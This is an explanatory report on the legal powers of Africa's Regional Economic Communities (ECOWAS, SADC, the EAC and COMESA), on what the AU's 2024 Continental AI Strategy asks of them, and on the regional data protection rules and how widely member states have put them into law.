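# Africa's Regional Economic Communities and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

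## What are the Regional Economic Communities, and what can they require of their members?

The African Union (AU) has 55 member states, covering the whole African continent. It replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002, and its founding treaty is the Constitutive Act. Heads of state meet in its Assembly and ministers in its Executive Council, while the AU Commission, a secretariat in Addis Ababa, prepares and coordinates their work. In July 2024 the Executive Council adopted a Continental AI Strategy, which relies partly on eight Regional Economic Communities to implement it. These are regional organisations with their own treaties and councils of ministers, and their powers over member governments differ considerably.

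Regional Economic Communities (RECs) are groupings of African states, each with its own treaty and legal personality, whose main aim is economic and social integration. The African Union (AU) recognises eight: the Arab Maghreb Union (AMU), the Community of Sahel-Saharan States (CEN-SAD), the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), the East African Community (EAC), the Economic Community of Central African States (ECCAS), the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD) in the Horn of Africa, and the Southern African Development Community (SADC). Africa has other regional bodies, such as the West African Economic and Monetary Union, but the AU does not count them as RECs.

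In the Abuja Treaty of 1991, in force since 1994, African governments agreed to build a common market in stages, with the RECs as building blocks. Each REC would first create a free trade area and then a customs union, whose members drop duties among themselves and charge the same duties on goods from outside. The RECs would later merge into a single African Common Market.

The four communities most prominent in this report have the members listed below. The COMESA list follows *COMESA and ECA convene second consultative workshop on regional sustainable tourism framework* (2026), a notice from the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA).

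| Community | Member states |
|---|---|
| ECOWAS (12) | Benin, Cabo Verde, Côte d'Ivoire, The Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Nigeria, Senegal, Sierra Leone, Togo |
| SADC (16) | Angola, Botswana, Comoros, Democratic Republic of Congo, Eswatini, Lesotho, Madagascar, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Seychelles, South Africa, Tanzania, Zambia, Zimbabwe |
| EAC (8) | Burundi, Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya, Rwanda, Somalia, South Sudan, Tanzania, Uganda |
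| COMESA (21) | Also in the EAC: Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda, Somalia, Uganda. Also in SADC: Comoros, Eswatini, Madagascar, Malawi, Mauritius, Seychelles, Zambia, Zimbabwe. In both: Democratic Republic of Congo. In neither: Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Sudan, Tunisia |

ECOWAS had fifteen members until 29 January 2025, when Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left. Their military governments had announced the withdrawal a year earlier, and the three countries have since built up their own Alliance of Sahel States. All three remain members of the AU, so AU decisions still address them, but new ECOWAS acts do not bind them.

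### How the AU and the communities are related in law

The treaties of all four communities are older than the AU. The Constitutive Act gives the African Union the task of coordinating and harmonising policies between the RECs, which is much less than a power to direct them. A separate Protocol on Relations between the African Union and the Regional Economic Communities governs how the AU and the RECs deal with each other. The Assembly adopted it in July 2007 through the African Union's *Decision on the Protocol on Relations*. The parties to the Protocol are the organisations themselves, and the text dated January 2008 required the signatures of the AU Commission's chairperson and the chief executives of at least three RECs for it to enter into force (African Union, 2008).

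Most of the duties in the Protocol are duties to cooperate. The AU and the RECs must coordinate their programmes to avoid duplication, exchange information and attend each other's meetings without a vote. The RECs also undertake to review their own treaties to align their "programmes, policies and strategies" with those of the AU, and each must report on its progress. But only a REC's member states, not its secretariat, can amend its founding treaty.

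Article 22 comes closest to giving the AU power to command a REC. It requires the AU Assembly to take measures, which may include sanctions, against a REC whose policies are incompatible with the aims of the Abuja Treaty or that falls behind the Treaty's timetable. The timetable concerns trade, namely free trade areas, customs unions and a common external tariff. Article 22 would have to be read generously to cover a REC that had merely neglected some other continental strategy. If governments are at fault for a delay, the AU issues its directives to them, not to the REC.

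One clause does favour the AU by making the Constitutive Act prevail in disputes over how the various treaties fit together. But it does not enable the AU Commission to write a regional regulation or make a council of ministers pass one. The process for resolving disputes is also weak. They go first to a Committee on Co-ordination, made up of the AU Commission's chairperson, the RECs' chief executives and the heads of several continental institutions. The Committee decides by consensus or simple majority and sends its policy decisions to the Executive Council as recommendations. If the Committee fails to resolve a dispute, the case goes to the AU's Court of Justice, which the AU has never set up.

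In practice, the African Union and the RECs try to divide the work. The African Union's *Decision on the Follow Up to the First Mid-Year Coordination Meeting* recalls that in January 2017 the Assembly called for a clear division of labour in line with subsidiarity, the principle that the level closest to a problem should deal with it where it can. The African Union's *Division of Labour between AU Commission, Regional Economic Communities and Member States* (2019), a paper for the July 2019 meeting in Niamey, set out their roles. The AU coordinates the making of continental policy. The RECs adopt regional policies "in line with the continental orientations", facilitate implementation and report every year. The member states implement the policies. The RECs' role in putting continental policies and legal instruments into effect is chiefly to "facilitate" and "support" the work, and the paper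 contains no penalty for a REC that does neither.

The arrangement between the AU and the RECs is still unsettled. The African Union's *Draft Protocol Amending the 2008 Protocol on Relations* (2019) was also before the Niamey meeting. *Defining AU–REC relations is still a work in progress*, from the South African think tank the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), describes how subsidiarity broke down over the conflict in the Central African Republic, where the AU and ECCAS competed to lead the peace process, and again when the AU and SADC disagreed over a disputed election in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The division of labour was on the agenda again at the leaders' mid-year meeting in October 2026. According to SAnews' *President Ramaphosa participates in AU Mid-Year Coordination Meeting in Egypt* (2026), the AU Commission's chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, told the leaders that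 a clearer division "is essential".

### From declarations to binding acts

Regional bodies issue many kinds of text, and the titles don't reliably indicate their legal force. The weakest is a declaration, in which leaders state a political intention but take on no legal duty. A strategy adds goals, dates and often a budget, but a government that ignores it breaks no law. A model law, such as SADC's on data protection, is a draft statute that a regional body offers to its members. It has no legal force until a national parliament enacts it, and the parliament may change it or decline to enact it.

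A protocol is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, normally after a set number have done so. Reaching that number can take years. The East African Community's *The Treaty* (1999) defines a protocol as any agreement that "supplements, amends or qualifies" the main treaty. Under the revised ECOWAS treaty, a protocol has the same legal force as the treaty itself.

The binding community act ranks highest on this ladder. A regional organ adopts it under powers the states have already granted, so it needs no new ratification. The ECOWAS act on data protection is an example. A ratified protocol may rank just as high in law, but the community act is placed above it here because fewer steps are needed after adoption before it binds the states.

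ECOWAS moved deliberately up the ladder. Its ministers had asked for a new legal regime and for "more appropriate deadlines" for its texts to enter into force, and ECOWAS (2006) responded with a protocol amending its treaty. That protocol took provisional effect on signature and needed nine ratifications to become definitive. Since then the community has worked through six types of act:

- Supplementary Acts, which bind member states and community institutions and become annexes to the treaty.
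- Regulations, which are binding in full and apply directly in every member state.
- Directives, which bind states to an objective and leave them the choice of means.
- Decisions, which bind only those they name.
- Recommendations and Opinions, which nobody can enforce.

COMESA (1993) has almost the same list, without the Supplementary Acts. The difference between a regulation and a directive matters for uniform rules, because twelve governments can carry out one directive through twelve different laws.

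### Who makes the rules, and who can enforce them

The ECOWAS heads of state, sitting as the Authority, adopt Supplementary Acts. The Council of Ministers enacts regulations, directives and decisions, and the ECOWAS Commission can issue implementing rules with the same force as the Council act they carry out. Members adopt acts by unanimity, consensus or a two-thirds majority, unless another protocol provides otherwise. The Commission must publish binding acts in the community's Official Journal within thirty days of signature, and each state must do the same in its national gazette.

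On paper, an ECOWAS regulation is law in Nigeria as soon as it enters into force. National constitutions complicate this. Under Nigeria's, a treaty does not have the force of law until the National Assembly enacts it, which leaves the status of rules made under a treaty open to argument. The 2006 protocol also requires states to adopt the "constitutional, legislative and regulatory provisions" needed to apply it fully, which suggests that its drafters did not expect direct application to work without national measures.

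The ECOWAS parliament advises and cannot enact law by itself, although the 2006 protocol provides for its "effective involvement" in decisions. The ECOWAS Court of Justice is stronger because its judgments bind member states, and since 2005 individuals have been able to bring human rights cases to it directly. But the court depends on national authorities to carry out its judgments, and governments have not done so in many cases.

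COMESA has similar rules but a different voting procedure. Directions and decisions of its Authority of heads of state bind the members, as do the regulations, directives and decisions of its Council of Ministers. The Council decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. However, if a state records an objection to a proposal and does not withdraw it, the proposal goes to the Authority, which decides only by consensus. A single government can therefore block a binding rule. Each state must "confer upon the regulations of the Council the force of law" in its territory, so a regulation binds the government at once but may still need a national statute before a court or a company has to follow it. The Council issued regulations for a customs union at Victoria Falls in June 2009 (COMESA, 2009).

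COMESA has no parliament, but it has a Court of Justice. Under the treaty text that COMESA (2023) publishes, a member state can take another member or the Council to that court for breaking the treaty. The Secretary-General can also start a case, but the government concerned first has two months to answer, and the officeholders of the Council then have a say in whether the matter goes to court. Private persons and firms can sue too, but anyone challenging a government's measure must first exhaust the remedies in the national courts.

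The EAC can require the most of its members because it is the only one of the four with a parliament that makes law. Under the treaty of the East African Community (1999), the Council of Ministers makes regulations, issues directives, gives directions to the Partner States (the EAC's term for its members) and submits Bills to the East African Legislative Assembly. Assembly members can also introduce Bills. A Bill that the Assembly passes becomes an Act of the Community once the heads of state assent, but a single head of state who persistently withholds assent can stop it from becoming law. Customs officers across the region apply the Assembly's Customs Management Act of 2004. On matters covered by the treaty, community law takes precedence over similar national law, and Partner States have passed statutes to give the treaty effect at home, including the Parliament of Tanzania's *Treaty for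 the Establishment of the East African Community Act*.

The East African Court of Justice has a First Instance Division and an Appellate Division. Anyone resident in a Partner State can ask it to rule on whether a national law or government action infringes the treaty. They do not need to go through the national courts first, but they have only two months to bring the case. Partner States must implement the court's judgments without delay, but as in West Africa, the court cannot itself force them to comply.

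Unlike the other three communities, SADC has no developed system of regulations and directives. Its Summit of heads of state decides by consensus, and under the SADC Treaty of 1992 those decisions bind the members. SADC makes its detailed rules through protocols, which generally need ratification by two-thirds of the members and bind only the states that join them. The SADC Parliamentary Forum brings national legislators together but cannot legislate. In 2021 the Summit agreed to turn it into a SADC Parliament, which would also be a consultative and deliberative body.

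Governments can also weaken a regional court they dislike, as SADC's members did with its Tribunal. In 2008 the Tribunal ruled, in a case brought by the farmer Mike Campbell and others, that Zimbabwe had broken the SADC Treaty by seizing farms without compensation. Zimbabwe refused to comply. In 2010 the Summit suspended the Tribunal, and in 2014 leaders signed a new protocol that would confine it to disputes between states. Since then, citizens and companies in southern Africa who think a government has ignored a SADC rule have had no regional court to turn to.

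### When a state belongs to several communities

Most African states belong to more than one REC, for reasons that UNECA's *Regional Economic Communities* describes as historical, political or economic. Six of the EAC's eight members and nine of SADC's sixteen are also in COMESA. Tanzania is in both the EAC and SADC, and the Democratic Republic of Congo is in the EAC, SADC, COMESA and ECCAS. ECOWAS shares no members with the other three main communities, although many of its states are also in CEN-SAD.

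The clearest conflict is over customs duties. The EAC Treaty defines a common external tariff as an "identical rate of tariff" on goods from third countries. Kenya belongs to the EAC's customs union and also to COMESA, whose Council has made binding regulations for a separate customs union. If the EAC sets a duty of 25 per cent on a product and COMESA sets 10 per cent, a customs officer in Mombasa cannot charge both. Such conflicts become more likely under the AU's Protocol, because every REC is expected to work towards a customs union. COMESA's founders anticipated the problem and allowed temporary exemptions in their treaty for Lesotho, Namibia and Swaziland (now Eswatini), which were already in a customs union with South Africa.

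States have more room in other subjects, where one national law may achieve the results that two directives require, and a state can often meet two standards by following the stricter one. Conflicts arise when one community requires what another forbids, or when both demand different procedures for the same transaction. COMESA members must "abstain from any measures likely to jeopardize" its aims, so a government might break its COMESA obligations by carrying out an EAC rule, and each community's court would apply its own treaty. Non-binding texts create no such breach, though a ministry with two of them still has to choose which to draft from.

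No general rule ranks one REC's law above another's. The AU's Protocol places the Constitutive Act above the regional treaties but does not rank those treaties against each other. Richard Frimpong Oppong's *The African Union, African Economic Community and Africa's Regional Economic Communities* identifies overlapping membership without clear principles of coordination as a difficult problem for African integration, and tralac's *Intra-Africa trade by REC* finds that the overlap complicates implementation. Governments mostly deal with the overlap case by case, by negotiating exemptions or by applying one community's rule and leaving the other's unenforced.

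## What does the Continental AI Strategy ask the communities to do?

The African Union (AU) took five years to arrive at a strategy for AI, as its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) recounts. In 2019 the AU's committee of communications ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh and called for a working group to study a common African position, a framework for building skills and an AI think tank. The committee approved a conceptual framework for a strategy in Addis Ababa in November 2023. The Executive Council endorsed the framework and told the AU Commission to speed up work on the full text, which the Commission prepared with technical support from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture.

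The drafting took a few months. In April 2024 the Commission held online consultations on the benefits of AI, its risks and ethics, the capabilities Africa needs, and regional and international cooperation. It then presented a draft at an online validation meeting on 9 and 10 May. The African Union's *Validation Workshop of The Draft Continental Strategy On Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) is the concept note for that meeting. Some participants had little time to prepare. KICTANet's *Validation of the AU, AI continental strategy, May 9-10 2024* (2024), a notice on a Kenyan digital policy mailing list, went out on the first day with an apology and said that anyone attending could propose changes. Communications ministers endorsed the Strategy at an online meeting from 11 to 13 June. The headline of Capital Ethiopia's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence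 Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024) was premature, because the Executive Council did not adopt the Strategy until its session in Accra on 18 and 19 July.

Experts from the RECs sat on the task force that guided the drafting. The acknowledgements list one official each from ECOWAS, ECCAS, the EAC and COMESA and two from SADC, but nobody from the AMU, CEN-SAD or IGAD. These officials were staff members giving technical advice, and their involvement does not commit any REC's council of ministers to the strategy.

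The adopted text has fifteen action areas, including public services, start-ups, datasets, skills, research, safety and investment. The two that concern the RECs most directly are AI governance "at regional and national levels" and regional cooperation.

### The tasks that name the communities

The most substantial task concerns law. The Strategy asks governments to check first whether their existing statutes on data protection, consumer rights, competition and similar subjects can deal with harm from AI, and then to look for gaps "with the support of the African Union and REC". Its examples are protection for gig workers, standards for government purchases of AI, and the approval of AI as a medical device. The Strategy does not define the support, so a REC could satisfy this clause with a single workshop. A REC could give more useful help by comparing its members' laws and showing a health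 ministry how its neighbours approve diagnostic software.

The RECs would also meet the AU and international partners in sub-regional forums to exchange ideas, develop "strategic frameworks" and encourage the use of AI. The Strategy does not name an organiser for these forums. Its wording on investment is weaker still. RECs "can play a key role" in encouraging governments and companies to spend more on AI in their regions, but the Strategy sets no target.

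The Strategy also gives the RECs a diplomatic task. They are to join member states and AU organs in a high-level coordination mechanism meant to strengthen Africa's part in global talks on AI. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) proposed a more ambitious "African Alliance on AI", a political bloc that would lead the continent's negotiations. It would have included high-level representatives of the RECs and member states, along with the political leaders of AU organs. The final version still includes the RECs but gives the leading role to the AU Commission, which oversees and coordinates the mechanism.

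Finally, the Strategy lists the RECs among the bodies whose staff need training. It gives the RECs, the AU's agencies and development partners a "central role" in developing and adopting AI across Africa, and says their staff should have the "skills, resources and tools" to carry it out. One of its guiding principles also commits the RECs to cooperate with everyone else so that African countries can manage their own data and AI.

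None of these tasks requires a REC to adopt an AI policy, draft a law or meet a deadline. A REC could do nearly everything the Strategy explicitly assigns to it by sending someone to the forums and the coordination mechanism, answering questions from governments and training a few officials.

### "Regional" actions without an owner

The Strategy calls a longer list of actions "regional" without naming a body to carry them out. These actions are hard to assign because the Strategy uses the word in at least two senses. In the phrase "continental, regional and national actors", "regional" can only refer to something smaller than Africa, such as a REC. But when the Strategy describes Mauritius as "leading the region" in AI readiness, the region is Africa. Its chapter on the "regional policy context" consists of AU frameworks, and the AU itself is preparing a "Regional Media and Information Literacy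 Framework". The passage on investment calls the area of a REC "sub-regional" in one sentence and a region in the next.

The table gives the most likely reading of each action, judging by its wording.

| Action | Likely meaning of "regional" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An independent AI ethics board to review applications to build novel, large-scale AI systems | All of Africa | There is one board, and its concern is the effect on "African societies" |
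| An instrument on data sharing and cross-border data transfers for AI | All of Africa | There is one instrument, and it must follow the Malabo Convention and the AU Data Policy Framework |
| A fund for responsible AI development | All of Africa | There is one fund, with regional and international donors |
| A database of AI uses in the public sector | All of Africa | There is one database |
| Councils to oversee national and regional AI governance frameworks | Unclear | The councils are plural and may exist at either level |
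| Harmonised rules on market access, taxation and intellectual property | Unclear | The recommendation refers to "regional levels", the matching action to Africa |
| Shared pools of data | Unclear | The pools are plural, with no stated boundaries |

The Strategy calls for flexible models of AI law that member states can adapt, drawing on "global and regional experiences", but it does not say who should write them. The AU could write one model and the RECs could help governments adapt it. But if each REC writes its own, Kenya, for example, could receive one from the EAC and another from COMESA. The Strategy also leaves open whether the data transfer instrument would be binding. Its purpose is to "guide" data sharing, which suggests it is more likely to be guidance than a binding act.

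The May draft helps to settle one case and shows how another became less clear. It provided for a "regional AI Observatory" to support the AU and its member states, but its monitoring chapter refers to "the African AI observatory", so the body was evidently meant to be continental. An Advisory Board on AI, not described as "regional", later replaced it. The draft also called for institutions to govern AI at "continental, regional and national levels". The final version mentions only "national and regional levels", and it is unclear whether the continental level was dropped or is now included under "regional".

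An action is easy to leave undone when no one is responsible for it. A REC secretariat can reasonably conclude that the ethics board is the Commission's job, and the Commission can conclude that the RECs should act first on the councils and data pools.

### How strong is the mandate?

The Strategy's executive summary ends with a call for action that lists seven items for the AU Commission, five for member states, two for the private sector and two for development partners, but has no list for the RECs. They appear only in the closing paragraph, as one of three levels at which coordination, fundraising and knowledge sharing will have to happen. The May draft had that paragraph but none of the lists, which were added between May and July.

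Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domestication, which they carry out by developing and implementing national AI strategies. They also evaluate their own progress, including budgets and targets, and the AU Commission is to build an African AI readiness index that compares states. A web portal will show the results, using data from member states, "regional AI observatories" and current studies. No REC has to report on what it has done under the Strategy, although the AU's 2019 division of labour expects annual reports from the RECs in general.

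Even the promise of training is weaker in the list of actions. The chapter on capacity describes the needs of REC staff, and the timetable includes the RECs among the bodies to strengthen in phase one, but the specific programmes are for the AU and its agencies, member states, and African policymakers and diplomats. The funding is just as vague. The May draft had a sentence on the cost of "regional programmes", with the placeholder "ZZZ million" instead of a figure, and the final version drops that sentence.

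The AU has been much more specific with the RECs on health financing than in the AI Strategy. In February 2026, its Assembly called on them to give their regional health financing hubs dedicated staff, budget lines and multi-year workplans, and to link the hubs with national working groups (African Union, *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions*, 2026). Although this is not an order, a REC that ignored it could be asked why it had not taken these specific steps, while the AI Strategy sets out nothing definite enough for a REC to be questioned in the same way.

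There is a reasonable case for a loose mandate. African countries differ widely in electricity supply, broadband, computing power, skills and data law, and the Strategy concludes that support must vary accordingly. When the AU adopted it, only six countries (Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal) had stand-alone AI strategies, so most RECs had few national policies to harmonise. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, a November 2026 paper by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni from the European think tank ECDPM, finds that progress on data protection and AI strategies is still uneven across the continent.

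The AU Commission also has no legal power to make a REC legislate. An instruction to pass a binding AI act would have suited ECOWAS much better than SADC, which works mainly through protocols. By leaving the form open, the AU let each REC choose an instrument that its members might accept. RECs have started work without being ordered to. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a draft was before EAC ministers in November 2026. *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States* (Whitehead, 2026) quotes COMESA's aim of harmonising policies, standards and regulations.

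These arguments justify letting the RECs decide the content and legal form of regional policy, but not omitting a reporting duty. The AU could have asked each REC to state by a set date which "regional" actions it would take on. This would have left the choice to the RECs, required no new legal power, and shown which actions none of them intended to take on.

### The timetable and what the AU has done since 2024

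The Strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. Phase one, in 2025 and 2026, is for governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training, including training at the RECs. The AU is also supposed to create the Advisory Board and designate centres of excellence during this phase. A mid-term review in 2027 will inform phase two, which begins in 2028 and contains the core projects. As phase one nears its end, the review is the next scheduled opportunity to give the RECs clearer tasks.

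The five-year implementation plan matters because it could assign the "regional" actions to particular bodies, but its history is confusing. In a May 2024 notice, KICTANet told participants that the plan would be filled in before the ministers met in June. The June draft referred to an appendix with actions, targets, a schedule and costs. Yet the Strategy adopted in July has no such appendix, and lists the plan among the things the AU Commission still has to develop. Six weeks later, the African Union (2024) described the Strategy in a press release of 28 August as already "complemented by" a five-year plan.

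By April 2025 the AU was describing the plan as in use. In a statement carried by Future Media News (2025) and by the Ethiopian state news agency (ENA, *African Union Champions AI for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation*), the AU said it was using the plan to help member states put AI into their development plans and establish "harmonized national AI strategies". Neither this statement nor the August release includes a schedule or a budget, so it is unclear whether the Commission has finished a detailed plan or was referring to a general programme of support. Neither text gives the RECs a task. A REC might expect to lead the harmonising of national strategies, but in both texts the AU helps governments directly.

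It is also unclear whether the Advisory Board has been set up. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), from a ministerial meeting on 16 April, welcomes the work of an AI Advisory Group on Governance, Peace and Security, chaired by Samson Itodo. But the Strategy provides for two separate bodies: an Advisory Board to help the AU and member states with AI governance in general, and an expert group on peace and security. The Advisory Group's title fits the expert group better, and the communiqué does not identify the group as the Board. The communiqué also leaves unclear whether the monitoring portal is running. It asks the Commission and the Advisory Group for periodic reports on AI risks and governance, but these would not replace a public record of each state's progress.

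Most of the AU's visible activity since it adopted the strategy has been political. In May 2025 Ethiopia and the AU Commission held a high-level dialogue on AI in Addis Ababa, and PIDA, the AU's infrastructure programme, reported participants from more than 40 African countries. In February 2026 the Assembly named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's champion for AI and digital health. It also chose a theme for 2027 that pairs the single African air transport market with new technologies for continental integration.

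Like the Strategy, the April communiqué addresses governments. In it, the Peace and Security Council, the AU's standing body on conflict, asked member states to speed up implementation. It mentioned the RECs once, in a general appeal for cooperation that also covers companies, universities, civil society and foreign partners. The Council urged the Commission to move faster on an African Fund for AI, which appears to be what the Strategy calls a "regional fund". It also directed the Commission to "explore" an African centre of excellence on AI. The Strategy had set aside two years for designating such centres, and the communiqué came in the second. The Council also wants to connect a network of national centres.

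## What data protection and digital rules have the regions made, and have states followed them?

Data protection law already applies to much of the AI in use in Africa. Banks that score borrowers with machine-learning models process personal data, as do police forces that match faces against a database. Akana and King'ori note in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* that some African statutes specifically restrict automated processing with legal effects on a person, and that regulators in Senegal and Morocco have acted against facial recognition. Data protection statutes do not cover AI that uses no personal data, which may include models that predict crop disease, and they set no general safety standard for AI. The regions have been making data rules since about 2010, long enough to check whether governments followed them.

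### The continental texts

The Malabo Convention, a treaty the AU adopted in June 2014, covers electronic transactions, personal data and cybersecurity. A state that ratifies it must pass a data protection law and set up an independent authority to enforce that law. The Convention protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated evaluation of them and have legal or other substantial effects. It allows personal data to leave the AU only if the destination protects the data adequately or the national authority authorises the transfer.

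The treaty needed fifteen ratifications and took nine years to get them. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth in May 2023 and São Tomé and Príncipe the sixteenth in February 2024, according to the AU's official list (African Union, 2024). The total was still sixteen of the AU's 55 member states in October 2025, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025). Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* (2026), a campaign page, gives a total of twenty for 2026 but does not list the countries.

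Chatham House blames the slow progress partly on the treaty's structure. Most governments had passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection, but joining the Convention meant accepting everything at once. The Convention also has no mechanism for monitoring compliance, one of several gaps the Youth Democracy Cohort lists.

The AU Data Policy Framework of 2022 is guidance and needs no ratification. It gives the RECs a larger role than the Convention does. Some of its recommendations are for member states, and others are for the AU Commission, the RECs and other regional institutions jointly. The joint tasks include creating a mechanism for cross-border data flows, a common system for classifying data, and a body to coordinate transfers of personal data within Africa. The Framework does not settle whether the Commission or the RECs should do this work, and the Continental AI Strategy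 leaves the same question open for its proposed data-transfer instrument.

AU member states validated an African Continental Health Data Governance Framework in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026). The framework is meant to guide national laws on health data, but the AU's policy organs have not yet considered it for adoption.

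### The ECOWAS act of 2010 and its revision

ECOWAS is the only one of the four main communities with a binding act on personal data. Its heads of state signed the Supplementary Act in Abuja on 16 February 2010. The Act leaves most of its implementation to national law (ECOWAS, 2010). Each member "shall establish a legal framework" for privacy and an independent data protection authority, but the article on authorities weakens this by adding that a state without one "shall be encouraged" to create it. The entry-into-force clause requires publication in the community's Official Journal and in each member state's gazette, so a government that never published the Act could argue that it had not taken effect.

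The main duties fall on data controllers, the firms and public bodies that decide why and how to process data:

- They must declare most processing to the national authority. Some kinds need its authorisation first, including the use of biometric data, genetic data or national identification numbers.
- They need the person's consent, or one of four other grounds, such as a contract or a legal obligation.
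- They must collect data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it in a way incompatible with that purpose.
- They may not process data on ethnicity, health, religion or political opinion, subject to a list of exceptions.

Two other rules in the Act matter for AI. A decision with legal effect on a person may not rest solely on automated processing that profiles them or evaluates their personality. The Act allows no exceptions, even if the person consents. The other rule covers data transfers, but only to countries outside ECOWAS. A controller may send data to such a country if that country provides adequate protection, and must inform the national authority first. The Act does not expressly guarantee that data can move freely between member states.

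ECOWAS took at least two years to revise its 2010 data protection Act. Officials from ministries and data protection authorities validated a draft in Accra in November 2024, with EU and German support (ECOWAS, *Member States Experts Validate the Revised Supplementary Act A/SA.1/01/10*, 2024). Digital ministers considered the updated framework in Freetown on 27 March 2026 and forwarded the results of their meeting for formal adoption (ECOWAS, 2026). The ECOWAS Parliament gave a favourable opinion on 15 May (allAfrica, *West Africa*, 2026), and the heads of state adopted the revised Act on 19 July, on the recommendation of the Council of Ministers (ECOWAS, *Final Communique*, 2026). Under the 2010 text, a revision enters into force the same way as the original, through publication by every member state.

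Lukanda (2026), in *ECOWAS Strengthens Its Data Protection Framework*, an opinion piece for the law firm Ofori Law Africa, describes the revised Act as closer to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since 2018. Firms will be able to use standard contractual clauses, which are pre-approved contract terms, to transfer data within ECOWAS. Transfers outside Africa will face stricter safeguards. The Act also covers breach notification, data protection officers, and rights to erase data or take it to another provider. Lukanda expects national implementation to follow, but this will depend on whether governments are willing to legislate a second time.

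In ECOWAS's *Strengthening Regional Data Ecosystems* (2025), officials listed plans for a regional data-sharing agreement and a connected network of West African data protection authorities, but neither project had started. Either could help with the cross-border problems that the 2010 Act did not resolve.

### SADC's model law and the EAC's framework

The SADC Model Law on Data Protection came out of HIPSSA, a project to harmonise information and communications policy in sub-Saharan Africa. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, ran the project with EU money. SADC's ministers adopted the model law in November 2012, together with model laws on electronic transactions and cybercrime, and ITU experts then helped several governments draft national bills.

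Like the ECOWAS Act, the SADC model law provides for an independent authority, limits the reuse of data, gives sensitive data extra protection and includes a rule on automated decisions. Its rules on transferring data abroad are more developed. They distinguish between SADC members that have put the model law into their own legislation and all other countries, to make transfers easier within the group. Someone has to decide which members qualify, but SADC has no regional data protection authority that could do so. National parliaments can also drop the distinction. South Africa's statute, for example, applies the same conditions to transfers to any foreign country.

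The East African Community (EAC) has a less specific text, the Framework for Cyberlaws, which officials drafted with help from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The Council of Ministers adopted it in 2010. It makes detailed recommendations on electronic contracts, signatures and computer crime, but on privacy it mainly recommends further work. The EAC could have gone much further, since its Legislative Assembly can pass binding Acts. Its newer data work includes the Eastern Africa Regional Digital Integration Project, which the World Bank approved in 2023 and whose aims include building a regional data market.

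### COMESA's competition rules

COMESA also began with model laws, including one on electronic transactions and a 2011 draft cybersecurity bill. These deal more with electronic contracts and computer crime than with privacy, and COMESA has not since adopted a binding act on personal data. It has instead used competition law to regulate some of the companies that such an act would cover.

According to Businge (2026), in *COMESA launches 2025 Competition and Consumer Protection Regulations*, COMESA's Council of Ministers approved new Competition and Consumer Protection Regulations on 4 December 2025, and these have since entered into force, replacing the 2004 rules. They ban "dark patterns", meaning web designs that manipulate users, without requiring proof of harm in each case. They also allow the COMESA Competition and Consumer Commission to designate large platforms as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper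 may not favour its own services, discriminate against smaller businesses or use customers' data unfairly to gain an advantage. Companies must notify the Commission of a digital merger worth at least $250 million if it involves operations in two or more member states, even if turnover and assets fall below the usual thresholds.

In February 2026 the Commission began investigating whether Meta had changed the terms of WhatsApp Business to shut out rival AI assistants while favouring its own, according to *Tech Giants Google, Safaricom Reviewed New COMESA Regulations* (Natoolo, 2026). The Commission said it had reasonable grounds to suspect that Meta was dominant in the common market.

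These regulations don't replace national privacy laws, which people still need if they want a hospital to correct a medical record or an employer to explain an automated rejection. There is some overlap, though. In *General Statement and Implementation of the United Nations Guidelines for Consumer Protection* (Mwemba, 2026), the Commission's chief executive lists the disclosure of consumers' personal information among its concerns about online payments. The regulations differ most from the regional data texts in enforcement. COMESA has an agency that can investigate a company itself, while ECOWAS, SADC and the EAC leave data protection to national authorities.

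### How many states have a law and a regulator?

The table counts general data protection statutes enacted by the end of 2024, using each community's current membership. The figures for regulators are minimums, because some authorities exist in law long before they begin work. The Malabo Convention figures come from the AU's July 2024 list.

| Community | Regional text on personal data | Members with a law | Members without a law | Regulators at work | Malabo ratifications |
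|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOWAS | Binding act | 8 of 12 | The Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Sierra Leone | At least 6 | 6 |
| SADC | Model law | 13 of 16 | Comoros, Mozambique, Namibia | At least 8 | 5 |
| EAC | Framework of recommendations | 6 of 8 | Burundi, South Sudan | At least 5 | 1 |
| COMESA | No dedicated act | 15 of 21 | Burundi, Comoros, Djibouti, Eritrea, Libya, Sudan | At least 9 | 3 |

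The Gambia has since passed a data protection law, on 29 September 2025, according to Data Protection Africa. Its new Information Commission has joined the network of African data protection authorities, according to The Point's *Info Commission attains full NADPA-RAPDP membership* (2026). At least nine of the twelve ECOWAS members now have such a law. The withdrawal of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger also affects the ECOWAS figure, because all three had data protection laws.

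Whether a state has ratified the Malabo Convention is a poor guide to its domestic data protection rules. Mozambique and Namibia ratified it without having a general data protection statute, while Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania have data protection laws and regulators but have not ratified it.

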